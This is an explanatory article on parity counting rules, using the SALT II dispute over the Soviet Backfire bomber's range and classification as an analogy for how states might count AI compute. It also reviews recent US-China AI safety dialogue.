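# What counts toward a state's AI total: the Backfire bomber dispute and commercial computing power

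## Parity counts and the items that are hard to classify

A parity count is a tally of agreed items on each side that two states use to keep their holdings equal or at a fixed ratio. The United States and the Soviet Union built one for long-range nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT, 1969–1979). Two states could try the same with AI compute, the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models.

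Agreeing on equality is the easier part. Each side owns things that resemble the limited item without quite being it, so the two also need a counting rule: the rule that decides whether an item enters the tally, and at what weight. A made-up case:

- State A has 2,000 missiles and long-range bombers that both sides agree to count.
- State B has 1,900 of these, and also 300 bombers whose range the two sides dispute.
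- Leave the 300 out and A is ahead, 2,000 to 1,900; put them in and B is ahead, 2,200 to 2,000.

The arsenals are the same in both halves of the last line. Under an agreed ceiling of 2,000, B could build another 100 weapons if the disputed bombers are excluded, but would have to scrap 200 if they are counted. If each disputed bomber instead counts as a fraction *w* of an item, B's total is 1,900 + 300*w*, which equals A's 2,000 when *w* = 1/3. A negotiator who chooses *w* can therefore give either state the lead, or produce exact parity, without changing either arsenal.

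The 300 bombers had a real counterpart in the SALT II talks, the Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire. It was a bomber for regional war, but it could perhaps reach the United States.

### SALT I, Vladivostok and SALT II

The first round of talks, SALT I, ended on 26 May 1972 with a treaty on anti-ballistic missile systems and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based and submarine-based missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with more than the United States. It did not count bombers, so negotiators did not have to define a strategic bomber.

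That changed in November 1974, when President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a successor. Each side could have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, a total that included both missile launchers and heavy bombers. The outline left out what Moscow called forward-based systems, the US nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles in Europe and Asia that could strike the Soviet Union. Each borderline aircraft, if counted as a heavy bomber, would now use up one of its owner's 2,400 places.

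Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed *SALT II* (1979) in Vienna on 18 June, though the United States never ratified it. The treaty set an overall ceiling, the aggregate, of 2,400 from entry into force and 2,250 from 1 January 1981. Each state could choose its own mix of weapons within that ceiling. The treaty defined "heavy bomber" mostly by a list of aircraft, which named the B-52 and B-1 on the American side and the Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types on the Soviet side, but not the Backfire.

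Most items in the aggregate counted as one, but a bomber that carried long-range ballistic missiles added as many items as the largest number of such missiles its type could carry on one mission. If it carried nothing else, the aircraft itself did not count. Once a state had developed and tested one launcher for an intercontinental missile, every launcher of that type counted, apart from a limited number for testing and training. The negotiators needed such blunt rules because each side had to check the other with "national technical means", which in practice meant satellites and other sensors outside the rival's territory.

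### Chips, data centres and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. A data centre houses thousands of these chips, with the power supply, cooling and networking they need. The chips are used for training, which sets or changes a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds), and for inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs such as a chatbot's reply. Much of the hardware can do either. Frontier training, the training of models at or near the most capable level of the day, takes many thousands of chips on a fast common network, usually for weeks or months.

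Chips differ in speed, so a rival would learn little from counting them. The usual fix is to count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s and 5,000 chips of twice the speed holds 20,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 calculations a second at the numerical precision common in training, so 10,000 of them could do at most about 8.6 × 10^23 in a day, though real workloads get well below that.

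The unit doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and considerably more memory, which helps when running large models, yet it counts as one unit. Even so, the unit is finer than SALT's. In SALT's aggregate, a silo for the Soviet RS-20, a missile that had flown with ten warheads, counted the same as a silo for a single-warhead missile, so the negotiators had to add separate ceilings for multiple-warhead missiles.

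### Four tests for a disputed item

A borderline item can be counted or excluded on four grounds: what it can do, what its makers built it for, how its owner deploys it, and how fast the owner could change it. SALT II does not list these grounds, but it applies each of them somewhere in its clauses.

The most natural way to classify an item is by its capability. A land-based launcher counted as intercontinental if its missile could fly more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. Range is a physical quantity with an obvious connection to what both sides feared, but it is harder to define when it depends on flight conditions. For cruise missiles, the negotiators had to specify that range meant the distance flown in the missile's "standard design mode" until the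 fuel ran out. They set no figure for bombers, which can refuel in the air and fly high or low. A future type of bomber would count if it could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior to" the types on the list, and a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, was to agree on the criteria later. For AI chips, the obvious measure of capability is computing speed, which does not distinguish a chip in a shopping site's data centre from one in a weapons laboratory.

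A purpose test instead classifies an item by what its designers intended. SALT II limited the term "bombers" to airplanes "initially constructed to be equipped for bombs or missiles", which excluded an airliner with the same range. Launchers for space exploration were also excluded, although a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has most of what a long-range missile needs. The oddest case is the Tupolev-142, a Soviet anti-submarine aircraft derived from the Tupolev-95. The Tupolev-95 was on the list of heavy bombers, but the two sides agreed that the Tupolev-142, in its configuration at the time, was a different type. A purpose test is attractive to the owner, who knows the original purpose, but a rival has to infer it, and the machine can physically be used for something else later.

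Deployment covers where an item is, what it works with and what it does from day to day. SALT II counted a ballistic missile launcher on any nuclear-powered submarine, whatever the missile's range, presumably because the submarine could carry it close to its target. Launchers used only for testing or training did not count, but their number could not grow by 15 percent or more. All the intercontinental missile launchers around the Soviet towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk counted towards the ceilings for multiple-warhead missiles because of their location alone. A short-range strike aircraft could reach Soviet territory from West Germany but not from Kansas, so a test based on deployment would also count American forward-based systems, which the United States did not want. The test's weakness is that an owner can redeploy an item after it has been classified.

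The remaining test is conversion time, meaning how long a state would need to convert uncounted capacity to the use being limited. SALT II counted weapons in storage, in mothballs or under repair, because their owner could return them to service. It also barred both sides from converting space launchers into launchers for intercontinental missiles, or aircraft other than bombers into heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that served as tankers. To keep them out of the total, it agreed to give them "functionally related observable differences" within six months of the treaty's entry into force. These are physical features, visible to the other side, that show an aircraft cannot perform a heavy bomber's mission. A conversion test is the most relevant to a state worried about a surprise, but it is also the hardest to apply, because the state must estimate how quickly its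 rival could do something it has not yet done.

The tests can easily give different results. A commercial data centre with 50,000 H100-equivalents, used all day to answer chatbot queries, would count under the capability test but not under the tests of purpose and present deployment. Under the conversion-time test, the answer depends on whether its operator would need hours, weeks or a new network to start a large training run, which outsiders may not be able to determine. Each side in a negotiation also has an incentive to judge its own equipment by purpose and its rival's by capability.

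### Where US-China diplomacy stands

A parity count for AI compute is a proposal. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced an agreement that limits or counts AI chips, and their announced commitments concern talking to each other about risks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes a different Cold War parallel, in which some people liken the two governments' planned channel for AI incidents to the "red telephone". The comparison with SALT's counting is an analogy that neither government has adopted as a negotiating position.

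The United States and China agreed to the present round of AI safety talks, a new one, at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two economic officials, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chaired the talks.

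Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to the incident channel and to a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quoted both the American and Chinese texts. They nearly match, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the State Council wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on chips.

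Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would call for using the channel. By mid-November it was still not operational, and the two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials, as VOA reported in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), expected the next round to cover a common grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents and wider participation by other countries, but did not list chip limits.

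Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") notes that China's summary of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems. Even if both sides fully kept the commitment, it would govern only how their armed forces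 use AI and would not change how much compute each side has.

Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese summary mentioned chips, CNA reported in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The United States restricts China's chip supply unilaterally, through export rules that it tightened that same week. Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Little in the past few months contradicts him, though the same governments had no AI incident channel, even on paper, before September.

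聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue gets under way") gave 27 November as the date of the next US-China AI dialogue session, and neither government appears to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* ("China responds to Washington's warning to its companies ahead of the Miami summit"). Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency there, wants an AI safety "pact" at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what form the pact would take, according to Enikos's summary of Politico's reporting, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("A 'coalition of the willing' for AI").

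## How far the Backfire could fly

Whether the Backfire belonged in the count seemed at first to depend on whether it could reach the United States, and with how much fuel to spare. American analysts had no aircraft to test, so they calculated its range from photographs and some intercepted signals. By the end of 1976, their estimates differed by as much as 3,500 km.

### The aircraft

The Tu-22M is a twin-engined bomber with swing wings, which spread for take-off and fuel-efficient cruising and fold back for supersonic flight. The Soviet government ordered it from the Tupolev design bureau in 1967 and wanted a range of 7,000 km without refuelling, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tu-22M Backfire (Tupolev)*. It was an entirely new aircraft, although its designation suggests a variant of the older Tu-22. Tupolev designed it for medium-range bombing and for attacks on American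 aircraft carriers, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*.

Accounts differ on when the Backfire was first sighted. In *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a study for a State Department seminar in 1979–80, Colonel Stephen Croker placed the sighting at the Tupolev factory in Kazan in July 1970. The Space Review, drawing on a declassified report by American photo-interpreters, gives August 1969.

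The first version, the Backfire A, had large pods on its wings that caused drag, and it fell short of its intended range. Tupolev built only a handful. The Backfire B, which an American satellite photographed in November 1971, had longer wings and no pods. It entered service in about 1974, and American agencies argued over this version during most of the SALT II talks.

### Radius and range

An aircraft's range is the distance it can fly before its fuel runs out. Its combat radius is how far out it can go and still get home. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a paper critical of the arms talks, defines the radius as half the range, though a crew that keeps a fuel reserve will manage somewhat less. By that definition, an aeroplane with a range of 10,000 km has a radius of 5,000 km. The Soviet side quoted a radius, while the best-known CIA and US Air Force estimates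 were ranges, so the figures can't be compared directly. Moscow's radius of 2,400 km is equivalent to a range of 4,800 km, which is nearly half the Air Force's 10,000 km, not a quarter.

The Backfire's classification could also depend on whether its reach was measured by one-way range or by radius. SALT II's 5,500 km threshold for land-based missiles was a one-way distance. The American agencies' estimates of the Backfire's one-way range were all above that threshold, and their estimates of its radius were all below it.

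Both measures depend on how the crew flies. A jet like this burns least fuel per kilometre at high altitude and below the speed of sound, so it flies farthest that way. Near a defended target, however, a crew might fly low to avoid radar, where the denser air increases drag. In May 1975, the journal International Defense Review put the Backfire's radius at 6,000 km if it stayed high throughout and 4,250 km if it flew the middle part of the mission low, in figures that the Heritage Foundation reprinted. A supersonic dash also uses a lot of fuel. In the same figures, the engines burn 0.64 kg of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust in normal running and 2.1 kg with the afterburners lit.

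The more weapons a bomber carries, the less fuel it can carry at its maximum take-off weight. Croker listed a maximum take-off weight of 270,000 pounds (122 tonnes), an empty weight of 114,790 pounds and a fuel load of 150,110 pounds. With full tanks, the aircraft would have had only about 5,100 pounds left for its crew and weapons, though its maximum payload was 22,075 pounds. To lift the full payload, it would have had to carry about 17,000 pounds (11 percent) less fuel.

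According to the 1975 figures, refuelling in the air increases the high-altitude radius to 8,700 km. The crew could also fly one way and land in a third country, in which case the relevant figure is the range rather than the radius. Donald Rumsfeld, as Secretary of Defense, said that Backfires on such missions could cover virtually all of the United States without refuelling or Arctic bases.

### The estimates side by side

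Croker reported that the first American analysis gave the Backfire a maximum subsonic range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, a clear intercontinental capability. The intelligence agencies soon disagreed about the aircraft's purpose. In the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972), a joint estimate, all but the Air Force thought the Backfire was best suited to targets in Europe and Asia.

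In Moscow in January 1976, Henry Kissinger asked what flight profile the Soviets had assumed for their figure for the Backfire's radius, and what the range would be at high altitude and subsonic speed. *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant* reports that General Kozlov answered neither question and just repeated that the "maximum operational" radius was 2,200 to 2,400 km. That figure might have been accurate for a flight with a long low-level or supersonic stretch.

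An asterisk in the table marks a figure obtained by doubling a radius or halving a range. The table lists a profile only where the source gives one.

| Date | Whose estimate | Flight profile | Combat radius (km) | One-way range (km) | Range in nautical miles | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | First US analysis | Subsonic | 4,420–4,820* | 8,840–9,630 | 4,775–5,200 | Croker |
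| Undated, initial | Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Unrefuelled | about 5,000 | 10,000* | 5,400* | Federation of American Scientists |
| Undated, initial | CIA | Unrefuelled | about 3,700 | 7,400* | 4,000* | Federation of American Scientists |
| May 1975 | International Defense Review | High altitude throughout | 6,000 | 12,000* | 6,480* | Heritage Foundation |
| May 1975 | International Defense Review | High, then low, then high | 4,250 | 8,500* | 4,590* | Heritage Foundation |
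| January 1976 | Soviet delegation | Not disclosed | 2,200–2,400 | 4,400–4,800* | 2,380–2,590* | Kissinger |
| December 1976 | CIA and State Department | Unrefuelled | 3,260–3,840* | 6,528–7,686 | 3,525–4,150 | The Space Review |
| December 1976 | US Air Force | Unrefuelled | 5,000* | 10,001 | 5,400 | The Space Review |
| Undated, revised | DIA | Unrefuelled | about 4,000 | 8,000* | 4,320* | Federation of American Scientists |
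| Undated, revised | CIA | Unrefuelled | 3,360–3,960 | 6,720–7,920* | 3,630–4,280* | Federation of American Scientists |
| By April 1978 | Agencies and aerospace firms | Various | 2,800–4,800* | 5,600–9,700, if the source means statute miles | 3,040–5,210 | Heritage Foundation |

The last row gives a broad range that covers most of the contractor studies, which aren't listed separately. Before the CIA's reanalysis, North American Rockwell, General Dynamics, Britain's Royal Air Force and the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division had all estimated ranges well above the agency's new one. Croker added studies by the US Navy's intelligence centre, Canadian agencies and two McDonnell Douglas teams, in St Louis and California. He wrote that the studies together indicated the Backfire had a marginal ability to fly one way over the United States at high altitude and land in a third country.

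### Why the same aircraft got different ranges

The analysts started with pictures. By the mid-1970s, American satellites could resolve details smaller than 30 cm, and interpreters could measure a Backfire against a Tu-95, whose dimensions they knew, on the same airfield. From the outer shape they estimated the internal volume, from the volume the fuel, and from the fuel the range. The last step follows a standard equation for a jet in steady cruise:

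range = (V / c) × (L / D) × ln(W₁ / W₂)

Here V is the speed and c is the fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust. L/D, the ratio of lift to drag, measures how efficiently the airframe flies, while W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. A photograph is some help in estimating the weights, less help with the drag, and hardly any with the engines' fuel consumption.

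Small disagreements about the inputs to this equation multiply. For an aircraft that weighs 54 tonnes without fuel, the logarithm is ln(108/54) = 0.69 with 54 tonnes of fuel and ln(122/54) = 0.82 with 68 tonnes, so the larger load adds about 18 percent to the range. If the more optimistic analyst also assumes 10 percent better lift-to-drag and 10 percent lower fuel consumption, the estimated range grows by a factor of 1.18 × 1.1 / 0.9, or about 1.44. The Air Force's 10,001 km was 1.41 times the midpoint of the CIA's estimate. These differences in assumptions are invented, but they suggest that two competent teams could end up that far apart without either of them faking anything.

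The disagreement was mainly over assumptions of this kind. In August 1976 the CIA answered a complaint from Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, who wanted to know why its new range estimate was so much lower than everyone else's. The agency replied that the older studies had all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines were a more powerful version of those on a supersonic airliner, and that take-off and cruise aerodynamics were ideal. New intelligence had changed those assumptions. The declassified reply doesn't describe that intelligence, but The Space Review infers from the document's security markings that it included satellite images and intercepted communications. A discussion of the landing gear suggests that the CIA also had photographs from take-off or landing, and one source claims that it had data radioed from test flights.

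Keegan and the CIA disagreed even about the effect of visible changes to the aircraft. Keegan argued that the Backfire B's larger wing gave it more range, while the CIA cited an unpublished NASA study in which the extra drag cancelled the gain. A naval intelligence officer who reviewed the dispute that month concluded that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

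The refuelling probe raised the same problem. In 1971, American intelligence noted a Backfire refuelling from a tanker near the Ramenskoye test centre outside Moscow, and every Backfire seen up to 1976 had a probe. The Air Force took this as a sign that the Soviets meant the aircraft to fly long distances. But a probe is of little use without tankers, and the Soviet Union had only about 50, which also had to serve its existing heavy bombers. The CIA saw no sign that Moscow was building more for the Backfire. In 1978, the Heritage Foundation cited reports of a new tanker based on the Il-76 transport, which would have weakened the argument that the Soviets had too few tankers.

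The US government didn't want its tanker fleet drawn into SALT, because American bombers depended heavily on aerial refuelling. According to Croker, the intelligence first supplied to the US negotiators therefore covered only the Backfire's unrefuelled performance.

Each side accused the other of bending the evidence. Critics in the press suggested that the CIA had lowered its figure to help the administration reach an agreement. *Letter to the Honorable Howard H. Baker, Jr. from George Bush* (Bush, 1976) and the papers filed with it defended the study. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, wrote to Aviation Week that nobody had ever asked him to slant intelligence. The accusation against Keegan was more specific but is third-hand. A McDonnell Douglas engineer told the aviation writer Bill Sweetman that his team had produced the CIA's numbers and that Keegan had threatened the company's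 F-15 fighter contract unless it changed them, which the company refused to do.

Sweetman had good reason to believe the engineer's numbers, because he had reached similar ones himself. In 1977 he and a colleague at the magazine Flight International traced a grainy published photograph of a Backfire and used it to draw a plan and side view. They reasoned that the thin outer wings couldn't hold much fuel, and that the tanks couldn't run all the way forward to the cockpit because the aircraft would go out of balance as it burned the fuel. They estimated that it carried 50 tonnes of fuel, well below the 68 tonnes in the 1975 trade figures.

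### From Murmansk to New York

Backfires flew reconnaissance missions from the Kola Peninsula, mostly from the Murmansk area, from 1976. The shortest path from there to New York is an arc of a great circle over Greenland and eastern Canada. Its angle *d*, measured at the centre of the Earth, follows from the two latitudes and the difference in longitude:

cos *d* = sin 68.97° × sin 40.71° + cos 68.97° × cos 40.71° × cos 107.09° ≈ 0.529

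That makes *d* about 58.1 degrees. At 111.2 km a degree, the distance is about 6,460 km, or 3,490 nautical miles.

At the low end of the CIA's December 1976 range estimate (6,528 km), a Backfire from Murmansk would have reached New York with fuel for another 70 km. At the high end (7,686 km), it would have had fuel for about another 1,230 km. That was too little to reach Cuba, the obvious friendly place to land, because Havana is about 2,110 km beyond New York. On the Air Force's figure of 10,001 km, the crew could have bombed New York and landed in Havana with fuel for about another 1,430 km. Returning to Murmansk would have required a range of 12,920 km, more than any estimate in the table. These comparisons assume a straight path in still air and no low-level flying over the target.

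A crew flying from a Pacific base might have been able to return home, because Anadyr, on the Bering Sea, is only about 3,970 km from Seattle. The round trip would have been easy by the Air Force's estimate and just possible by the DIA's revised radius of 4,000 km, but the CIA's revised radius of 3,360 to 3,960 km falls 10 to 610 km short. A large force would also have had to gather at a remote base first. Most of the intelligence community expected staging the aircraft from northern Siberia to be difficult, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and even the Heritage Foundation thought that concentrating many bombers there would be strategically counterproductive.

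Rumsfeld's claim about one-way missions seems to depend on a range close to the Air Force's estimate. If the CIA's lower estimate was right, a Backfire flying from Murmansk could barely have reached New York and could not have reached Texas.

### What the agencies agreed on

Croker wrote that by early 1975 the agencies agreed that the Backfire had at least a marginal intercontinental range without refuelling, that it was an excellent weapon for regional attack, and that the Soviets were dividing it almost equally between their long-range air force and their navy. The December 1976 national estimate kept most of this agreement, but the CIA and the State Department called the bomber's unrefuelled capability against the United States "marginal", while the DIA and the Air Force called it "significant".

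The agencies disagreed more about how the Soviets would use the bomber. The CIA and State Department considered intercontinental missions unlikely, and thought Moscow would almost certainly improve the aircraft or build suitable tankers before assigning many Backfires to such missions. The DIA, the Army, the Air Force and the Energy Research and Development Administration agreed that regional and naval attack were its main missions at the time, but still considered it a threat because the Soviets could use its range whenever they chose. Only the Air Force predicted that some Backfires would have missions against the continental United States.

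A better range figure would not have ended the argument, because an aircraft that can barely reach New York and cannot return is a poor intercontinental bomber but can still destroy the city. According to Croker, the Pentagon's SALT staff later described the Backfire as "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber".

### What became known later

The Space Review gives the Backfire's actual range as 3,700 nautical miles, about 6,800 km, and concludes that the CIA was right. The Air Force's figure was too high by nearly half. Even the CIA's estimate may have been too high for the Backfire B, the aircraft in service when the agencies wrote their 1976 estimates. Russian figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists give it a range of only 5,100 km. With that range, it would have run out of fuel over Quebec on the way from Murmansk to New York. The same figures give 6,800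 to 7,000 km for the Backfire C, which had new engines and air intakes and first flew in June 1977. But the Russian figures come without a payload or flight profile, so they may not be comparable with the American ones.

Officials in Washington had heard about the newer version before the talks ended. In *Backfire*, a short memo from January 1979, CIA director Stansfield Turner asked his staff about the "new configurations" that members of Congress had raised with him. One of his officers had agreed at the hearing that they would probably extend the aircraft's range.

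In 1992 Sweetman found a Tupolev fact sheet that gave the fuel load as 54 tonnes. His estimate from the photograph had been 4 tonnes too low, and the trade figure 14 tonnes too high.

Forecasts of the fleet's size were also too high. In 1976 an outside panel called Team B, which reviewed the CIA's evidence and reached gloomier conclusions, predicted that there would be 500 Backfires by 1984, but there were 235. Team B had not calculated the bomber's range itself and had only compared the CIA's and the Air Force's estimates.

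The Soviets later removed the refuelling equipment from all their Backfires, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the United States never had hard evidence that the crews rehearsed intercontinental strikes. But press reports in the late 1980s cited a defector who said that crews regularly trained at such ranges and that every Backfire base kept screw-in probes in storage. In 1990 the DIA still said the aircraft could carry out intercontinental strikes, but only "when equipped with a refueling probe".

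## How SALT II left the Backfire out of the total

American officials first raised the question of whether to count the Backfire in 1973 and settled it only weeks before the Vienna summit of June 1979. In between, they proposed counting all the aircraft, counting only the later ones, capping them separately, postponing the question, and restricting how the Soviets could use them. The agencies argued about the bomber's range throughout, but the offers changed mainly with how much Washington valued its own aircraft in Europe and its new cruise missiles.

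### Two meanings of "strategic"

According to Croker, the Soviet and American governments both preferred to leave bombers out when they first prepared for arms talks in 1968. The Soviets didn't want to discuss their air defences, which any talk of bombers would have brought up. The Americans accepted that strategic and tactical aircraft were hard to distinguish. Their Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw little point in limits when both sides were already cutting their bomber fleets.

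In SALT I, which opened in November 1969, the Soviet delegation called a weapon strategic if it could attack the other side's homeland, regardless of its range. The American delegation wanted to define strategic weapons by intercontinental range. Forward-based systems therefore met the Soviet definition but not the American one. A Backfire that could reach New York on a one-way flight arguably met both.

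The Interim Agreement of 1972 left out forward-based systems. Croker describes its higher Soviet missile totals as compensation for American advantages in multiple warheads, forward-based systems and heavy bombers. In SALT II, the United States wanted equal totals, which would end that compensation, so American officials expected Moscow to raise forward-based systems again. A Pentagon history chapter, also titled *SALT II*, lists four replies that they prepared in 1972:

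- refuse to discuss the subject until the two sides had settled the main weapons;
- promise not to build up these forces in ways that would undermine the agreement;
- offer token measures;
- demand that the Soviets include every equivalent weapon that could reach American forces or bases.

Henry Kissinger, who chaired the interagency committee on SALT, thought the last reply effectively conceded that the talks should cover "fringe systems". A demand to count the Backfire risked much the same concession.

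### Kissinger's remark and the rival drafts

In 1973 Paul Nitze, who represented the Secretary of Defense on the US delegation, tried to include the Backfire in the Geneva discussions of heavy bombers. The head of the delegation, U. Alexis Johnson, consulted Kissinger, who told the team to drop the issue. Before the Vladivostok meeting of November 1974, Pentagon staff wanted a footnote that listed the aircraft as a heavy bomber, but the proposal never reached Kissinger's committee. The joint statement from Vladivostok did not mention bombers.

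Right after the meeting, Kissinger gave a background briefing to the journalists travelling with him. When one asked about the Backfire, he said that the B-52 and the B-1 counted as heavy bombers, but that the Backfire did not, nor did the American FB-111, which weighed less than half as much as the Backfire. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, wanted the Soviets to count about 50 Backfires. Kissinger then told senators that the question was still open, and he allowed the delegation to raise it in Geneva.

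James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that the Soviets would ever count the Backfire but told Johnson to try. He also spent seven hours with experts and General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs on the delegation, and could not change their view that the Backfire was a heavy bomber. The Soviets presented a draft treaty in February 1975 that left the Backfire out, and the American draft in March included it.

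Johnson soon lost confidence in his own side's case, partly because the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed about the aircraft. By May the working group on definitions was quarrelling so bitterly that he ordered his delegation to stop trying to define "heavy bomber". He had also concluded that Moscow would never agree to count the Backfire, because it would have to give up another weapon for each one.

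The force levels of the time support him. American officials in 1972 put the Soviet force at about 2,500 missiles and bombers and their own at about 2,200. The United States had room for about 200 more under the 2,400 ceiling, so it could have counted all 75 of its FB-111s without retiring a missile. Counting both medium bombers would have required additional cuts only from the Soviets.

### Partial counts and separate ceilings

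In September 1975 Kissinger suggested a different arrangement to Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* explains that the Backfire and sea-launched cruise missiles would go into a category of "hybrid systems" with its own limit, outside the 2,400. A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that carries a warhead. The United States was years ahead in building them, and an observer cannot reliably tell a cruise missile's range or warhead from the outside, according to the editor's note to a monograph by Huisken.

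According to a State Department document, the offer allowed each side 275 "marginally strategic" systems, which meant Backfires for the Soviets, and FB-111s and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges of 600 to 2,000 km for the Americans. The number matches the 75 FB-111s and 200 cruise missiles that Schlesinger favoured trading against Backfires. When Kissinger discussed that trade with his aides, one asked what the United States would get for the Backfires. Kissinger answered "eyewash for Congress", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Another objection was that Congress would see a new ceiling on the total, and adding 275 to 2,400 does give a higher total of 2,675 a side.

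By January 1976, when Kissinger was about to leave for Moscow, President Ford had approved a sequence of offers. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for 19 January, the first was a modified "Option IV", which exempted Backfires built before 3 October 1977 and counted later ones toward the total of 2,400. It also counted American ships with long-range cruise missiles under the separate ceiling of 1,320 for multiple-warhead missiles.

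Ford understood that the exemption would cover the first 120 aircraft. Croker describes these as already built, but the minutes and the briefing paper by Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security assistant, both put the cut-off more than 20 months ahead (*National Security Council Meeting on SALT*, 1976). An exemption with a future cut-off gives the owner a reason to build faster before that date.

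If Moscow refused, Kissinger could also leave 115 tankers and other variants of the older Soviet heavy bombers out of the count. He reasoned that the Soviets could convert these to bombers about as easily as they could send Backfires on intercontinental missions, so he treated this as equal to leaving out 115 more Backfires. The next fallback, "Option III", excluded the Backfire from the 2,400 limit and capped it separately at 300 to 400, in exchange for a limit on American ships with cruise missiles.

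The table applies each rule to a made-up fleet of 300 Backfires. Its last column subtracts any older aircraft that the same offer would have removed from the total.

| Rule | Backfires counted in the 2,400 | Older Soviet aircraft released | Net places used |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, March 1975 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Modified Option IV | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Option IV with older variants exempt | 180 | 115 | 65 |
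| Option III, separate cap of 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet draft, February 1975 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kissinger did the same calculation at the meeting and told his colleagues that the Soviets would gain only 65 more Backfires from Option III than from the exemptions. By then, the difference between counting the Backfire and not counting it had shrunk to about 3 percent of the total.

The separate cap also needed a way to equate bombers with cruise missiles, which nobody had. Fifty ships with 15 launchers each would carry 750 missiles, or two and a half for each of 300 Backfires. But General George Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pointed out that a Backfire could carry as many as eight bombs. On that basis, 300 aircraft could deliver 2,400 weapons, more than three times as many as the ships. In a paper held at the Ford Presidential Library, the Pentagon also suggested a trade by weight.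 The Soviets could keep 300 to 400 Backfires, with about 3 million pounds of payload, if they gave up roughly the same carrying capacity in new heavy missiles. That works out to 7,500 to 10,000 pounds per aircraft, less than half the maximum payload in Croker's figures.

Kissinger doubted that the ratio mattered much. He expected the Soviets to build far more than 300 Backfires without an agreement, and he didn't think the United States would have cruise missiles on 50 ships by 1983 or 1984. He said that no American programme would be limited and that the basic problem was "pure public relations". Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger, was more worried about the precedent for later talks on "grey area" weapons.

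In Moscow on 21 January, Brezhnev insisted that the Backfire was not strategic. Scowcroft told Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* that Gromyko had privately ruled out postponing the issue. Gromyko called postponement a present to the United States, since in Moscow's view the aircraft should not count anyway.

That evening Kissinger proposed a version of the separate cap, with a limit of 275 Backfires until the end of 1982 in exchange for a limit of 25 American ships with cruise missiles. He also offered to lower the overall ceiling to 2,300. He argued that if the Backfire's radius was only 2,200 to 2,400 km, as the Soviets claimed, it belonged in a group with ship-launched missiles of up to 2,500 km, which the United States was willing to limit. Kissinger had told the National Security Council two days earlier that the United States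 would not have 25 such ships by 1982, so the limit on ships conceded little.

Brezhnev did not reject the idea outright and asked for a recess until noon the next day. But the Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, "guaranteed" that the Politburo would never count the Backfire, because its backers had promoted it as a weapon for regional attack. Kissinger went home without an agreement.

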